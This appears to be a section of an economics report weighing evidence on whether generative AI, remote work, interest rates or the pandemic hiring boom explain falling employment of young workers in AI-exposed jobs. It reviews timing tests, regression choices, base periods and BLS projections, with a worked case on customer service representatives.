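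The studies also measured different outcomes. Lambert and Schindler measured the junior share of hires, while Dominski and colleagues measured the number of young workers. Suppose a call centre hires 100 people a year, 80 of them juniors, and a chatbot cuts this to 50 hires, 40 of them juniors. The junior share is still 80 percent, but the number of juniors hired has halved. Customer service representatives account for about a quarter of the decline that Dominski and colleagues found, and their jobs could well have changed in this way. Such a change would also help explain why Lambert and Schindler's AI estimate rose when they left out office support jobs.

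"Junior" covers different people in the two studies. Roughly two thirds of all hires count as junior in Lambert and Schindler's data, so many junior hires must be over 30. Their hiring data also come mostly from LinkedIn, which office workers use more than other workers do. Revelio adjusts for this, but Lambert and Schindler applied the adjustment in only some of their regressions. The decline in the household survey is largest among young people without a degree, and a source that misses many of them would understate the decline.

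The studies also cover different periods. Lambert and Schindler's comparison runs from before the pandemic to 2025, so it covers the whole move to remote work but only the first years of generative AI. Dominski and colleagues start in early 2023, when most of that move was over, and end in mid-2026. In their data, the decline was smaller in the three-year periods that end in 2025. Remote work could have caused most of the decline up to 2025, and AI an increasing share since. Lambert and Schindler say their findings concern only relative hiring up to 2025, and Emanuel and her co-authors expect that AI may matter more later.

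Both teams compare office work with very different jobs. About two fifths of Dominski and colleagues' estimate comes from occupations with small increases in exposure, such as nursing, where the number of young workers held steady or grew. Hospitals may be hiring young nurses because the population is ageing. That would make office work look worse by comparison, whether researchers score jobs on AI or on remote work.

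Occupations that AI affects but that people can't easily do from home would be a better test. Mechanical engineering is one, at least in Emanuel and colleagues' classification. Its AI exposure rose as much as that of customer service work in Dominski and colleagues' scores. The number of mechanical engineers under 30 fell by about 23 percent between early 2023 and early 2026, the same as for customer service representatives. Remote work is unlikely to have caused the fall among engineers. But the roughly 60,000 households in the monthly household survey include only around fifty young mechanical engineers, by a rough calculation, so the fall could be partly chance.

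## Whether exposed jobs weakened before ChatGPT

If generative AI caused the weakness in exposed jobs, the weakness should not have begun before employers could use it. Several groups of researchers have tested this, usually with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the dividing line. They found that exposed jobs were already weakening before then, based on data on American unemployment claims, graduates' first jobs, and British pay and job advertisements. This is good evidence that something else started the decline, but much weaker evidence about what has kept it going.

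### What a timing test can show

A timing test works best when the suspected cause arrives all at once. Frank and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's launch was a jump in public awareness and use, while the models improved continuously. The length of the tasks that leading models can complete half the time doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 and about every three months from 2024. An effect that grew at that pace would have no clear starting month.

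Employers may also act before they have the technology. A firm takes years to recoup the cost of training a beginner, so one that expects software to do beginners' work soon could stop recruiting them now. But employers in the experiment kept their hiring plans after seeing proof of AI's abilities, which counts against this explanation. It is also hard to believe that many employers were planning around chatbots in early 2022.

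A decline that began before ChatGPT does not rule out a later effect of AI. Suppose an occupation was losing 2 percent of its young workers a year in 2022 for other reasons and is losing 4 percent a year by 2025. AI could have caused the extra loss, but researchers can measure AI's effect only by estimating how long the original decline would have lasted.

### Unemployment claims from 2015 to 2025

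Frank and colleagues used monthly reports that US states send to the Department of Labor on people claiming unemployment insurance. The reports sort claimants by their last job into 22 broad occupation groups. For each group, state and month from January 2015 to October 2025, they calculated

unemployment risk = 4 × claimants ÷ (4 × claimants + employed workers)

The reports cover one week in each month, and multiplying by 4 scales the count up to a month.

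Exposed occupations normally have a lower risk than others, and their advantage grew in 2020 and 2021, when many of their workers could work from home. This advantage shrank sharply from early 2022 and vanished in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. The table gives the average risk, in percent, for five of the groups, from most to least exposed.

| Occupation group | 2015–19 | 2020–21 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
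|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.8 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.3 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Architecture and engineering | 3.4 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Construction and extraction | 11.8 | 16.9 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Risk rose after 2022 in 20 of the 22 groups, by 87 percent in computing and 5 percent in construction. But 2022 was an unusually good year. Only computing, arts and entertainment, and legal work had a higher risk in 2023–25 than before the pandemic, and the increase was large only in computing.

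In the quarterly figures, risk in the most exposed occupations started rising after a low in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's launch. Frank and colleagues argue that if AI were the cause, risk should have kept rising as firms adopted it.

Frank and colleagues also ran a statistical search for dates when the level of risk changed, without specifying ChatGPT's launch. It found breaks in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 at every level of exposure. Two features of the search weaken this as evidence that risk began rising before ChatGPT. The search required at least 12 months between breaks, which may be why these are exactly 12 months apart. It also fits a flat average to each stretch, so the April 2022 break may mark the end of the fall from pandemic levels instead of the start of a rise. The only break confined to the more exposed occupations came between April and June 2023,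 after ChatGPT's launch, though Frank and colleagues describe risk from then on as flat or falling.

The 22 groups are broad. Office and administrative support alone combines 51 occupations, so a large loss among customer service representatives could be hard to see in the group's average. Coverage is also uneven. California, where much of the technology industry is based, reported no claimants from computing occupations in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020 to October 2025. Leaving the state out does not change the national timing, but Frank and colleagues found that California was one of a few states where computing workers' risk rose after ChatGPT's launch.

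The most important gap in unemployment claims data is that they leave out people who have never had a job. Many young workers who lose a job also don't qualify for benefits. The payroll study found that employers were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, which would barely affect claims. Claims can therefore level off after 2022 while young workers' employment keeps falling.

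### The federal funds rate

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, about when the claims data turned. To see how much this might explain, Frank and colleagues let the difference in risk between exposed and unexposed occupations vary with the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the Federal Reserve steers. In their simplest version of this model,

risk in a fully exposed group ÷ risk in an unexposed group = 10^(−0.467 + 0.075 × interest rate)

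The exposed group's risk is 66 percent lower at an interest rate of zero (a ratio of 0.34) but only 19 percent lower at 5 percent (a ratio of 0.81). The rise in interest rates would be enough to account for most of the narrowing.

Frank and colleagues then added a term for the months after ChatGPT's launch. When they assumed the effect of exposure was the same at all interest rates, the launch appeared to raise the exposed group's relative risk by about 80 percent, a highly significant result. When they let the effect vary with interest rates, the estimate turned slightly negative and was no longer significant. A test for a ChatGPT effect that ignored interest rates would therefore have found a large one that may not exist.

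Frank and colleagues do not claim that interest rates caused the change, partly because the Federal Reserve raises rates when the job market is strong. The data also can't separate the effects of interest rates and AI well. The rate had been above 3 percent in only two months of the study period before ChatGPT's launch, so high rates and ChatGPT came at almost the same time. The regression could be attributing to interest rates an effect of AI.

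The pandemic may also distort the estimate. Interest rates were near zero in 2020 and 2021, when office workers kept their jobs by working from home and restaurant workers lost theirs. The model has no separate term for those years, so part of the apparent link between low rates and safe office jobs may be due to the lockdowns.

### Graduates' first jobs

Because claims data miss new entrants, Frank and colleagues also studied LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class they calculated

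job gap = 100 × (the class's share of exposed jobs started that month − its share of all jobs started that month) ÷ its share of all jobs started that month

If the class of 2022 took 10 percent of all first jobs that graduates started in a month but 12 percent of the most exposed ones, its gap would be +20. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed almost the same path, taking more than their share of exposed jobs in the first four months and losing that advantage by about the sixth.

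The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse than this both in the months before ChatGPT's launch and afterwards, with little change at the launch. The least exposed jobs had no such shortfall. But recent classes also fell short in well-paid jobs, whether or not these were exposed to AI, so Frank and colleagues concluded that the market for graduates had weakened broadly.

The shortfall for the class of 2021 is hard to explain by weak demand, because it began during the hiring boom. The measure compares each class with other graduates starting their first jobs, some of whom may have started late because of the pandemic. Remote work is another possible explanation for the shortfall.

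Frank and colleagues also used three million course syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's education covered tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's launch, graduates with more of this coursework found jobs slightly faster and earned slightly more, which is hard to reconcile with AI making their skills worthless. But the extra pay associated with exposed jobs shrank by about 70 percent for people who started after the launch. AI could have caused this drop, but so could a weaker market for office workers.

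### Pay and job advertisements in Britain

British data show a similar early start. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to rate how far generative AI could help with 44 work tasks in each of 25 occupation groups. They weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each task was to their jobs. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on the model. The order of jobs from least to most exposed was much more consistent across models, so Henseke and colleagues used rankings and ran every estimate nine times, once for each model.

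Researchers found that the pay advantage of more exposed occupations narrowed after 2022. Pay for a job three quarters of the way up the exposure ranking fell by about 2 percent relative to pay for a job a quarter of the way up. The decline appeared in all nine sets of ratings, but it began before ChatGPT.

New job advertisements also shifted away from exposed occupations after 2022 under all nine sets, again continuing an earlier trend. When Henseke and colleagues allowed jobs suited to remote work to follow their own path over time, seven of the nine estimates became significantly positive and the other two were slightly negative. The average could not be distinguished from zero, and almost all of its uncertainty came from the choice of model. An economist who had used only one model could therefore have confidently reported either a positive or a negative result, depending on the model.

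The pay finding is therefore stronger than the one for advertisements, but neither isolates an effect of AI. An early start in Britain suggests that purely American causes, such as a change in US tax law, can't fully explain the weakness in exposed jobs. But Britain also had lockdowns, a hiring boom and a rise in interest rates.

### Comparisons with earlier recessions

Young people tend to suffer most in any downturn, since firms that stop hiring shut out newcomers and keep existing staff. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether the recent decline looks different from earlier ones. They used government statistics on private employers and compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI and in the rest:

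relative change = (young exposed − young other) − (older exposed − older other)

The table shows employment changes in log points. The recent period uses late 2021 to autumn 2022 as its base and runs until the end of 2025.

| Group | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
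| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Relative change | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

Generative AI did not cause the declines in the first two columns, so ordinary downturns can produce a decline as large as the recent one. But the United States has not had a recession since 2020, and in 30 three-year windows outside downturns between 2004 and 2019, the relative change mostly stayed between −8 and +8. Older workers in exposed industries have also at least held steady this time, whereas they lost jobs in both earlier downturns.

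This is weaker evidence for the AI explanation than it appears, because the base period falls at the height of the hiring boom, which exaggerates the drop. The gap may also come from differences between sectors rather than from exposure. When Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, a gap this large appeared about 12 percent of the time.

They also questioned whether the decline came from hiring or from departures. Most of it came from departures when they counted every hire and departure, but from hiring when they left out jobs that began and ended within the same quarter. The total decline was the same either way. With the second method, the split was almost identical to that of the 2001 recession, which followed the collapse of the dot-com boom.

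Their results from the government's household survey give more direct evidence on timing. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, the relative change was only −1.8 log points from November 2022 to June 2025, but −12.7 from July 2025 to September 2026. A decline that appears three years after interest rates started rising fits a gradually improving technology better than it fits a shock in 2022. But the later estimate shrinks to −2.0, indistinguishable from zero, when each occupation in each state counts equally, so large occupations or states may account for most of the decline.

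### Four shocks to software developers

Software developers had been in heavy demand during the pandemic. In 2022, several things changed for them within months of one another.

| When | What changed for developers | Who else it should have affected |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Job advertisements peaked after the pandemic hiring boom, then fell sharply | Other staff at the firms that had over-hired |
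| 2022 tax year | US firms had to spread tax deductions for research spending, including developers' pay, over five years | Other research staff in the United States |
| March 2022 | Interest rates began to rise | Workers in any industry that depends on borrowing, such as construction |
| June 2022 | GitHub released Copilot, a tool that completes lines of code, to the public | Developers in every industry and country |

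The change to Section 174 of the US tax code could be expensive for a small firm. Under the old rule, a company that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers had no taxable profit. With the deduction spread evenly over five years, it could subtract only $200,000 in the first year and would owe tax on $800,000 it had already spent. The actual first-year allowance was even smaller. Frank and colleagues treat the effect on jobs as a hypothesis, because they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of it. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025, so any effect should since have begun to fade.

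Copilot is the only AI tool on the list, and in 2022 it was little more than autocomplete. Frank and colleagues note that it can't explain why claims rose at the same time among office, legal and engineering workers. Advertisements for developers had also peaked before Copilot went on general sale. The early drop therefore probably owes more to the end of the boom, interest rates and perhaps tax than to AI. Coding tools have become far more capable since, and AI is a more plausible cause of the later part of the decline.

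The evidence from pay is mixed. After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Falling demand for beginners would normally hold their pay down, but the average may have risen because firms mainly stopped hiring lower-paid engineers, or because fewer young people were available. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that several factors contributed to the steep fall in young developers' employment. Their wider result holds when computing occupations are excluded.

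### Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen on interest rates and timing

When the payroll study appeared, economists at Google blamed interest rates for its findings, while other critics pointed to over-hiring, remote work and the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used published estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to interest rates, and answered that the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly not the most rate-sensitive ones. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. They also split occupations in half by rate sensitivity, and young workers in the most exposed jobs did worse than average in both halves.

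In the August 2026 version of the payroll study, controlling for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25, from −17.9 to −17.8 percentage points. But the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020, mostly reflects industries that make goods, and does not distinguish young workers from old. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss how the 2022 interest-rate increases affected office work. For example, the increases could have badly hurt a software firm that relied on cheap money from investors, even if the measure did not show the firm as rate-sensitive.

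They argue that the decline was too large to be only the pandemic boom unwinding. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose to about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020. It was back to roughly its 2018–19 level by November 2022, then fell about 17 points below it. If the boom had only been unwinding, the decline should have stopped in late 2022, but it continued for more than three years, while interest rates levelled off and then fell.

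This is the strongest part of the reply, though a long decline does not necessarily mean that the cause was still growing. Suppose a firm hires 100 people aged 22 each year and keeps them all, so it has 400 staff aged 22 to 25. If it permanently cuts hiring to 80 a year in 2023, that single cut shrinks its young staff for four years, to 380, 360, 340 and finally 320 in 2026. In practice many young workers leave sooner, so the fall should end faster. The gap was still widening in mid-2026, which suggests that employers made further cuts after 2023. The cuts do not appear to be speeding up, since the shortfall grew by almost half a point a month up to July 2025 and by about a third of a point a month in the following year.

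Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded part of the critics' case on timing. When they control for changes that affect a whole firm, the decline among young workers in the most exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier fall at least partly to causes other than AI. In the data they had at the time, the effect was still growing. The results have since become more sensitive to how the regression is run, so the 2024 date is less certain than when they wrote their reply.

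## How to allow for a shock when estimating AI's effect on jobs

A researcher who wants to isolate AI's effect on jobs has to decide how to handle every other change since 2020. Some changes cancel out in a comparison, some need a control, and controlling for others makes the estimate worse. The right choice depends on which jobs each shock hit, how long it lasted and how it affected employment.

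### Classifying the shock

The first check is whether the shock affected AI-exposed occupations differently from others. If it affected both groups about equally, a difference-in-differences comparison over the same months removes most of its effect. If it didn't, the estimate of AI's effect includes part of the shock's effect, which is omitted-variable bias.

How to allow for a shock depends on the exposure score as well as the shock itself. In the spring of 2020, employment fell about twice as far in the occupations that Frey and Osborne had scored as high-risk as in other occupations. But in the Chicago Fed data for that year, employment fell less than half as much in jobs where Copilot is most useful as in jobs where it is least useful. A comparison that starts just before the lockdowns and ends before the recovery therefore makes older kinds of automation look more harmful to jobs than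 they were, and generative AI look less harmful.

Even a shock that hits every occupation equally can affect the estimate if it changes how quickly firms adopt AI. A general labour shortage, for example, gives every employer more reason to automate. The subtraction removes the direct effect of the shortage but not the effect of the extra automation it caused.

The second check is whether the shock has passed. A study can avoid a temporary shock by choosing start and end dates outside it, but a lasting shock keeps affecting jobs while AI spreads. Working from home, for example, rose from 5 percent of US workdays in 2019 to more than 60 percent during the pandemic and was still 25 percent in May 2026, according to David Deming, an economist who writes the newsletter Forked Lightning. Leaving out 2020 and 2021 removes the temporary peak but not the lasting fivefold increase.

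The third check is how the shock affected employment. In its pandemic scenarios, BLS assumed more spending on scientific research. That alone would have raised the projected number of physicists as fast as the number of epidemiologists, so BLS also had to change the industry's staffing pattern to direct the growth to epidemiologists.

In estimates of AI's effect on jobs, comparing occupations within one industry removes the effect of a change in what customers buy, because that change affects all the industry's jobs roughly in proportion. It does not remove the effect of a change in how firms divide up work. Remote work and AI both cause changes of this kind, so their effects are especially hard to separate.

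| Shock | Jobs it hit hardest | Duration | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdowns, 2020 | On-site service jobs, few of them exposed to language models | Temporary | Demand |
| Labour shortage, 2021–22 | Low-paid on-site jobs | Mostly temporary | Labour supply |
| Hiring boom and its end, 2021–23 | Office and technology jobs, many of them exposed | Temporary, with slow after-effects | Demand |
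| Higher interest rates from 2022 | Disputed | Temporary, with slow after-effects | Demand |
| Remote work | Office jobs, most of them exposed | Partly lasting | Organisation of work |

### Confounder or mediator

Researchers should normally hold confounders constant. Holding a mediator constant, however, hides part of AI's effect, because a mediator is a factor through which AI affects jobs. For example, if chatbots let a company shrink, a study that compares only companies growing at the same rate would miss the resulting job losses.

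Remote work in 2021 and 2022 came before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have caused it, and it isn't strictly a mediator of AI's effect on jobs. But remote work may have led firms to adopt AI sooner. If so, controlling for it can still remove part of AI's effect when a study measures exposure to AI instead of actual use.

In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, UCLA economist Gregor Schubert used US job advertisements to test the link between remote work and generative AI. He counted a firm as investing in generative AI if its advertisements mentioned the tools or skills. When the share of a firm's advertisements offering remote work was 10 percentage points higher in 2021–22, the share mentioning generative AI was about 0.4 points higher in the year to September 2024. Across occupations within the same firm, the effect was about 0.7 points. These effects are large because only about 0.1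 percent of the average firm's advertisements mentioned generative AI.

Firms that like new technology might adopt both remote work and AI, so Schubert used differences in remote work that came from competitors' pressure rather than the firms' own choices. A firm whose staff could work from home was more likely to let them if many other local employers could offer remote work too. He measured this pressure from the jobs advertised in 2019, and held constant how suited the firm and its local labour markets were to remote work. A version based on commuting times gave similar results.

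The method would fail if office firms in cities full of office firms adopted AI faster for some other reason, such as a larger local supply of people who knew how to use it. Schubert's results hold when he compares firms within the same metropolitan area, which reduces this worry. But he finds those comparisons less convincing, because the location in an advertisement for a remote job means little.

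Schubert suggests several ways in which remote work could lead firms to adopt AI. Firms that went remote invested in cloud systems and hired more technical staff and managers, which made AI easier to adopt. The effect of remote work on AI adoption was much larger at firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert thinks these firms found remote work unproductive and used AI to reduce their dependence on it.

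Deming makes a related argument in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. He describes a junior office job as routine tasks bundled with an apprenticeship. Remote work made the apprenticeship more expensive, because mentoring is harder at a distance. It also widened the pool of experienced people a firm could hire. In 2019 fewer than 4 percent of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace, while more than 12 percent of new hires do today.

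Routine tasks changed too, as work that people had done by talking across a desk turned into customer service tickets, shared documents and message threads. Deming compares this to the shipping container, which put goods into standard boxes that cranes could move. He argues that once office work was in a standard digital form, AI could do more of it. His evidence is mostly illustrative, such as a 2020 letter to JPMorgan's shareholders about becoming a digital-first organisation. Schubert's results support the link from remote work to AI adoption, but they don't show that juniors lost their jobs because of digital records.

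An example with ten invented occupations illustrates how this affects a regression. In the example, AI use lowers junior employment by one point for every 5 percentage points of use, and remote work affects junior employment only by raising AI use in exposed jobs.

| Invented occupations | Number | Share of work using AI | Change in junior jobs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High AI exposure, remote | 4 | 30% | −6 |
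| High AI exposure, on site | 1 | 10% | −2 |
| Low AI exposure, remote | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Low AI exposure, on site | 4 | 0% | 0 |

Suppose AI causes all the job losses, and the five exposed occupations lose 5.2 points on average. A regression on both exposure and remote work gives coefficients of −4 for exposure and −2 for remote work. It wrongly attributes some of the losses to remote work because remote work helps predict which exposed occupations actually used AI. A regression on AI use itself estimates AI's effect correctly.

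The example also shows why there may be no single answer to what percentage of the decline each cause explains. The losses add up to 26 points. Without AI there would have been none, so AI accounts for all 26. Without remote work, each exposed occupation would have lost 2 points, or 10 in total, so remote work accounts for 16. The two figures add up to more than 26 because 16 points of the losses needed both causes. This is close to Deming's view that remote work and AI "worked in sequence".

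If remote work both reduces junior hiring directly and speeds up AI adoption, an estimate that doesn't control for remote work overstates AI's effect, while one that does understates the effect. In that case, Lambert and Schindler's estimates for hires by state, −1.34 points without the control and −0.41 with it, are better read as a range than as a wrong answer and a right one.

The range is easier to interpret if researchers measure remote work before November 2022, when AI could not yet have changed it, and use records of AI use instead of exposure where these exist. It also helps if they say whether they are estimating what would have happened without AI or what would have happened without remote work.

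### Pandemic months in time-series models

Another way to estimate the counterfactual is to predict it from past data. A vector autoregression does this for several series at once, such as employment, prices and interest rates, by predicting each from the recent values of all of them. Including April 2020 in the data can badly distort the model's coefficients. The usual method picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors, so a month with an error 100 times the normal size counts as much as 10,000 ordinary months.

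The economists Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri proposed a simple fix, which was to assume that the shocks of the pandemic months came from the same model but were much larger. In simplified form,

y_t = α + A × y_(t−1) + s_t × e_t

Here y_t is the list of series in month t, A contains the coefficients, and e_t is a shock of ordinary size. The scale s_t is 1 in normal months and larger in the pandemic. If s_t is 100 in April 2020, the model divides that month's error by 100, so the month counts about as much as any other. Deleting the pandemic months would give similar coefficients, but the model would then assign almost no probability to another such shock and understate the uncertainty of its forecasts.

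In *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021), Serena Ng added a separate virus shock instead of making ordinary economic shocks larger. In her estimates, the virus shock had a much larger effect on activity than an ordinary unemployment shock but faded faster, with unemployment back to normal after about a year. *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock* (2021) describes a related procedure of hers, which uses the rate of positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths to predict each economic series, then analyses only the part they don't predict.

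The two ideas can be combined. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025), which estimates how far the euro area's output is from its sustainable level, takes its main coefficients from data through 2019. It then extracts a common pandemic factor from the eight quarters of 2020 and 2021 and allows for larger shocks by adapting Lenza and Primiceri's method to quarterly data.

All these methods were designed for the pandemic's most extreme months, which are easier for a study of AI to handle than the later effects. Giving extreme months less weight would leave most of the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 in the data, because no month of the boom was as extreme as April 2020. Subtracting what hospital admissions predict would also leave most of it, because the boom grew as infections became less disruptive. Remote work poses a different problem, because it may have permanently changed how firms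 hire. If it did, coefficients from 2019 would not describe hiring after the change, however the 2020 data are weighted.

### Choosing the base period

A base period works best when it and the end date are at the same stage of the shock. The years 2022 and 2025 were at different stages of the hiring boom. FRED's *Employed full time* series for customer service representatives shows how much the choice of base period matters for a single occupation.

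| Starting year | Full-time customer service representatives | Change to 2025 (1,928,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,863,000 | +3.5% |
| 2022 | 2,097,000 | −8.1% |
| 2023 | 2,157,000 | −10.6% |

Researchers also have to choose a start date for AI's possible effect on jobs. Deming thinks November 2022 is too early, because only 5.4 percent of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024. He prefers May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs software. The later date helps because the hiring boom was over by then, but it leaves little time to observe an effect, and any jobs lost to earlier chatbots would already be missing from the baseline.

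Cautious researchers would report results for several base periods and state in advance which period they trust most. Similar results are reassuring only if the periods fall at different stages of the shock.

### How BLS builds AI into its projections

BLS has to make a similar judgement about the future, because a new technology may break a trend before the break appears in any data. In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) explain that the agency normally adjusts its models only if its research gives clear expectations about how the technology will affect jobs, and they illustrate this with two earlier decisions.

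In the early 2000s, BLS adjusted its projections for workers who process photographs because digital cameras were already replacing film. It projected that their employment would fall 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. It did not adjust its projections for truck drivers to account for self-driving vehicles, since regulation and public safety concerns seemed likely to delay them. The number of heavy-truck drivers then grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023.

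Machovec and colleagues present both decisions as successes, and both were right about direction. But employment in photographic processing fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800, nearly three times the projected decline. Even where BLS recognised the technology in time, it greatly underestimated the speed of the change.

For AI, BLS first used published exposure scores to choose which occupations to study. It then researched how AI might replace workers, raise their productivity or increase demand for them. Where it found enough evidence, it changed the staffing patterns in its employment matrix, basing the size of each change on this research rather than on the exposure scores.

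The resulting projections for 2023–33 differ widely among exposed occupations. Machovec and colleagues report that BLS projected 17.9 percent growth in employment of software developers because it expected demand for software to outweigh the productivity gains. It projected growth of 5.2 percent for lawyers, who would still have to check what AI wrote, but only 1.2 percent for paralegals. It expected employment of insurance claims adjusters to fall by 4.4 percent as drones photographed damage and AI drafted the estimates.

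The newest BLS projections, published in August 2026, cover 2025 to 2035. BLS projects that total employment will grow by 3.5 percent, and that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0 percent, more than any other major group. It projects that computing and mathematical occupations will grow by 7.3 percent. BLS also expects AI to add jobs, including 120,400 in data processing and computing infrastructure.

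The exposure categories that accompany the new projections are partly dated because, according to BLS, their theoretical sources assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier. The projections still assume that technology will advance at about its past pace.

Projections for customer service representatives show how that assumption has worked so far. In *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34*, BLS expects limited demand for these workers. The table compares four rounds of projections. The 2025 figures are from BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines*, and the 2022 figures are from CareerExplorer, a careers website that repeats BLS's numbers.

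| Starting year | Jobs at the start | Jobs projected ten years later | Projected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,018,800 | 2,959,800 | −2.0% |
| 2022 | 2,982,900 | 2,820,200 | −5.5% |
| 2024 | 2,814,000 | 2,660,300 | −5.5% |
| 2025 | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 | −5.3% |

In each round since 2022, BLS has projected a decline of just over 5 percent over the decade. Yet the starting figure fell by 148,000 between 2024 and 2025, nearly as much as the projected loss for a whole decade. Each new round starts from the lower number and projects another slow decline. Anyone judging the projections needs to keep the old ones, because the latest round doesn't show how far earlier rounds missed.

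### Customer service jobs under three counterfactuals

The projection from 2019 is the most useful counterfactual for this occupation because its data predate both the pandemic and ChatGPT. It already accounts for some automation, since BLS attributed the expected 2 percent decline partly to the automation of customer service tasks, including internet self-service. Any shortfall from the projection is therefore a loss beyond the automation BLS expected.

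A straight line from 2019 employment to the 2029 projection gives 2,983,400 jobs in 2025. The actual number was 317,400 lower. Attributing the whole gap to generative AI assumes that nothing else has moved employment away from that line since 2019. The table shows how the gap changes under two other assumptions.

| Jobs in 2025 without generative AI | Number | Shortfall credited to AI |
|---|---|---|
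| BLS's 2019–29 projection, on a straight line | 2,983,400 | 317,400 |
| The same line, raised because total employment beat its projection | 3,052,600 | 386,600 |
| The same line, lowered by the shortfall in shop jobs | 2,718,000 | 52,000 |

The second row shows the estimate if the strong labour market was a shock that raised employment in every occupation by the same proportion. Total employment was 170.3 million in 2025, 2.3 percent above the straight line from BLS's 2019 projection. Adding that extra growth to the customer service forecast increases the shortfall attributed to AI. But an unexpected rise in employment elsewhere need not create more calls to answer, so this estimate of AI's effect is probably too high.

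The third row uses cashiers and retail salespersons as a comparison group. They also serve customers, but generative AI can do much less of their work. Together they had 8.9 percent fewer jobs in 2025 than the 2019 projection implied. Customer service representatives had 10.6 percent fewer than projected, a slightly larger shortfall. If the same forces affected all three occupations, little of the shortfall in customer service jobs can be attributed to AI.

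That comparison probably adjusts too much for the shock. The retail industry has more jobs than BLS expected, so shops did not cut cashiers and salespeople for lack of customers. They changed their staffing because of self-checkouts and online orders, and call centres have no checkouts to automate. But customers who learned to order through an app may also have stopped phoning, in which case part of the adjustment would be right. The third counterfactual depends on whether the change in how shops are organised also affected customer service.

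In 2022 the occupation was only about 18,000 jobs below its line. Nearly all the shortfall opened after that, too late for the lockdowns to have caused it directly. Employers also weren't reversing a boom in the occupation's total employment, which was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. The hiring boom could still have hidden an underlying decline that became visible when the boom ended. Starting from 2022 and using BLS's projection for 2032 gives a shortfall of 268,100, which still includes the effects of higher interest rates.

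An occupation's change in employment can also be compared with that of other exposed occupations. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported that employment in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8 percent. The 18 occupations held about 10 million jobs, so the group lost roughly 20,000. Customer service representatives alone lost 130,180 in that year. If they are in the group, as the article implies, the other 17 gained about 110,000 jobs, helped by fast growth among medical secretaries. Exposure alone therefore doesn't explain the decline in customer service, so either AI suits that work unusually well or something else also reduced employment.

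The size of the gap is weak evidence that the pandemic or generative AI caused it, because BLS projections have been off by this much when neither was a factor. BLS's own comparison showed that its 2008 to 2018 projection for this occupation was 320,700 jobs too low.

### Stating the forecast as scenarios

A single projected number doesn't show the assumptions that could make it wrong. The pandemic scenarios changed spending and staffing patterns separately, and a forecast for customer service could do the same with its two main assumptions, how much help customers ask for and how much of that help software provides. The table applies invented values of both to the 2,666,000 jobs in 2025.

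| Share of the work software takes over by 2035 | Customers need 5% more help | Customers need 15% more help |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.52 million jobs | 2.76 million jobs |
| 30% | 1.96 million jobs | 2.15 million jobs |

BLS's projection of 2.52 million for 2035 matches the top left figure, though BLS did not use these assumptions. The other three figures show how quickly the outcome changes as software takes over more of the work. A forecaster who publishes the whole table does not need to say which figure is most likely.

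The forecaster can also check each assumption separately. If actual employment in 2035 were 2.1 million, the forecaster could not tell why from that number alone, but could find out from companies' records of how many customer contacts they receive and how many of those software resolves. If a recession had cut contacts by a tenth, the forecaster could correct that assumption and still test whether software had taken over as much work as expected.
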